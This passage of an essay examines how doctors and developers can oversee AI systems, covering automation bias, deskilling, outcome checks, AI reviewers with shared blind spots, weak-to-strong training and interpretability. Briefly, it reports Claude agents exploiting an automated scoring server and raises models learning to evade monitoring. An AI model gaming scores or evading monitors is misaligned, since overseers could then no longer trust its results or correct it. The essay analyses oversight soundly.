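Even when a doctor could judge an AI system's work, using the system may make her worse at judging it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

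No patients were at risk in the experiment, and clinical systems are wrong far less often, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which AI made pathologists less accurate in 32 of 5,264 readings. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of them, so it had few chances to mislead the pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, while correct advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. When the AI changed an expert's mind, it therefore did harm more often than good.

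People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A confident resident may therefore mislead an attending just as easily. But a reviewer who has approved 500 correct renewals in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite research showing that as people rely more on AI, they catch fewer of its errors but remain equally confident.

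Supervisors may also lose the skills they need for judging. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel, looking only at colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true drop could be slight or large.

 

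The Hospitalist reports that the centers randomly assigned which of the later procedures to do without AI, so the endoscopists didn't choose them. But nobody randomized patients between the periods before and after, so the patients may have differed. The drop was larger in centers that had started with higher detection rates, which one would also expect if those starting rates, measured over three months, had been high by chance.

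A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A drop as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) is therefore unlikely, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

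Tsim and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it, and the second matters here because today's residents will later become supervisors. The seven inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps while they had AI, but in the adjusted analysis they were no better without it than they had been at the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance after training with AI, but they studied only six endoscopists. All this evidence concerns spotting growths on a screen, which is a very different task from judging a treatment plan.

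### Trusting AI only where someone can check the outcome

One repair is to hand over only tasks whose results people can check, so that the supervisor doesn't need to recognize good work by looking at it. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, that shows how well this can work. Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. The researchers could check for missed cancers without anyone having to read mammograms better than the AI, by counting the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported readers had probably not missed more.

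A hospital that counts every outcome instead of reviewing a sample also doesn't have to assume that observed work represents the rest. But someone has to do the counting, and hospitals could have checked the sepsis model's alerts against their patients' diagnoses all along. Outcomes are also least useful when harm is slow, rare or hidden, as the surgeons' experience suggests. And a hospital that follows this rule gives up AI advice on many of the hard decisions where better judgment would be most valuable.

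### Using AI to review AI

An attending who can't judge a whole treatment plan may be able to judge a single objection to it. If a second AI system reports that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, she can look up the patient's kidney function and the dose limit. Breaking work into claims this small could restore her ability to recognize good work. The second system could also read every case, so she wouldn't have to rely on a sample.

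Sánchez suggests why this might help. In mammography and colonoscopy, AI marks a spot that a doctor can inspect quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with difficult diagnoses.

However, the attending can't check an objection that no system raises, and systems that share a blind spot will all miss the errors that fall in it. Suppose three systems each miss 10 percent of dangerous errors. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only 1 error in 1,000. If half of each system's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 1 in 20.

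*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on real questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Models' confidence doesn't reliably identify the right answer either. In a small exploratory test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

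Kim and colleagues found another problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was mistaken. So an AI reviewer can face the same difficulty as an attending whose resident has become more skilled than she is.

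### Training a strong system with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor knows less. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels, and researchers see whether the student surpasses its teacher. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

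gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent with correct labels, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a student model trained on a weaker teacher model's labels could outperform its teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites their work and later studies up to 2025 as finding that such students still performed worse than models trained on correct labels. It proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, because the teacher's confident mistakes can do great damage when the student is given unfamiliar material.

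Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a larger gain. Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, spent a week on the problem and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Claude agents then worked on it for another five days and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents trained small models and could submit their attempts to a server for scoring. Anthropic reports that the agents also found unexpected ways to exploit the scoring. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production.

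If weak-to-strong training worked reliably, it would repair the comparison, because supervisors could get good work from a system without being able to judge all of it, as long as they could recognize enough good work to train on. But researchers can tell that a student has recovered 97 percent of the gap only because they have the correct answers. When nobody has them, a supervisor would have to trust that the method still works.

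### More tests and a look inside

A resident may see a few thousand patients during training. A developer could test an AI system on 100,000 recorded cases and repeat the whole test after every update, since each update resembles a new trainee. This would make the tested work more representative and reveal gaps that nobody would predict from human experience. Shared errors would become an advantage, because testing one copy tests them all and the developer can correct a fault in every copy. If the system made no serious error in 100,000 representative cases, its true rate of serious errors would probably be below 3 in 100,000.

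But someone has to know the right answers to those cases, so large tests don't restore the supervisor's ability to recognize good work. METR's difficulty with cheating shows that even automatically scored results may be open to interpretation. Recorded cases also contain only the information an earlier doctor thought to ask for.

An attending can't observe a resident's thoughts directly, but researchers can examine an AI system's internal workings and the reasoning it writes out. Knowing why a system behaved well during a test would give them better grounds for expecting it to behave well afterwards. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but said that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic has developed "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviors it learned during fine-tuning,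 a later stage of training. These reports could help reveal habits that ordinary tests miss, but a supervisor would still need to know whether a report was complete and true.

None of these methods gives an AI system something to lose. Making its developer liable, as Bressman and colleagues propose, would at least give the people who can change the system a reason to be careful. A slow release would limit the harm from shared errors. Suppose a flaw harms 1 patient in 1,000 and takes six months to discover, and each hospital uses the system for 200 patients a month. The flaw would harm about 12 patients if ten hospitals used the system, and about 600 if 500 did. A wider release might reveal the flaw sooner, but only if the hospitals pool their records.
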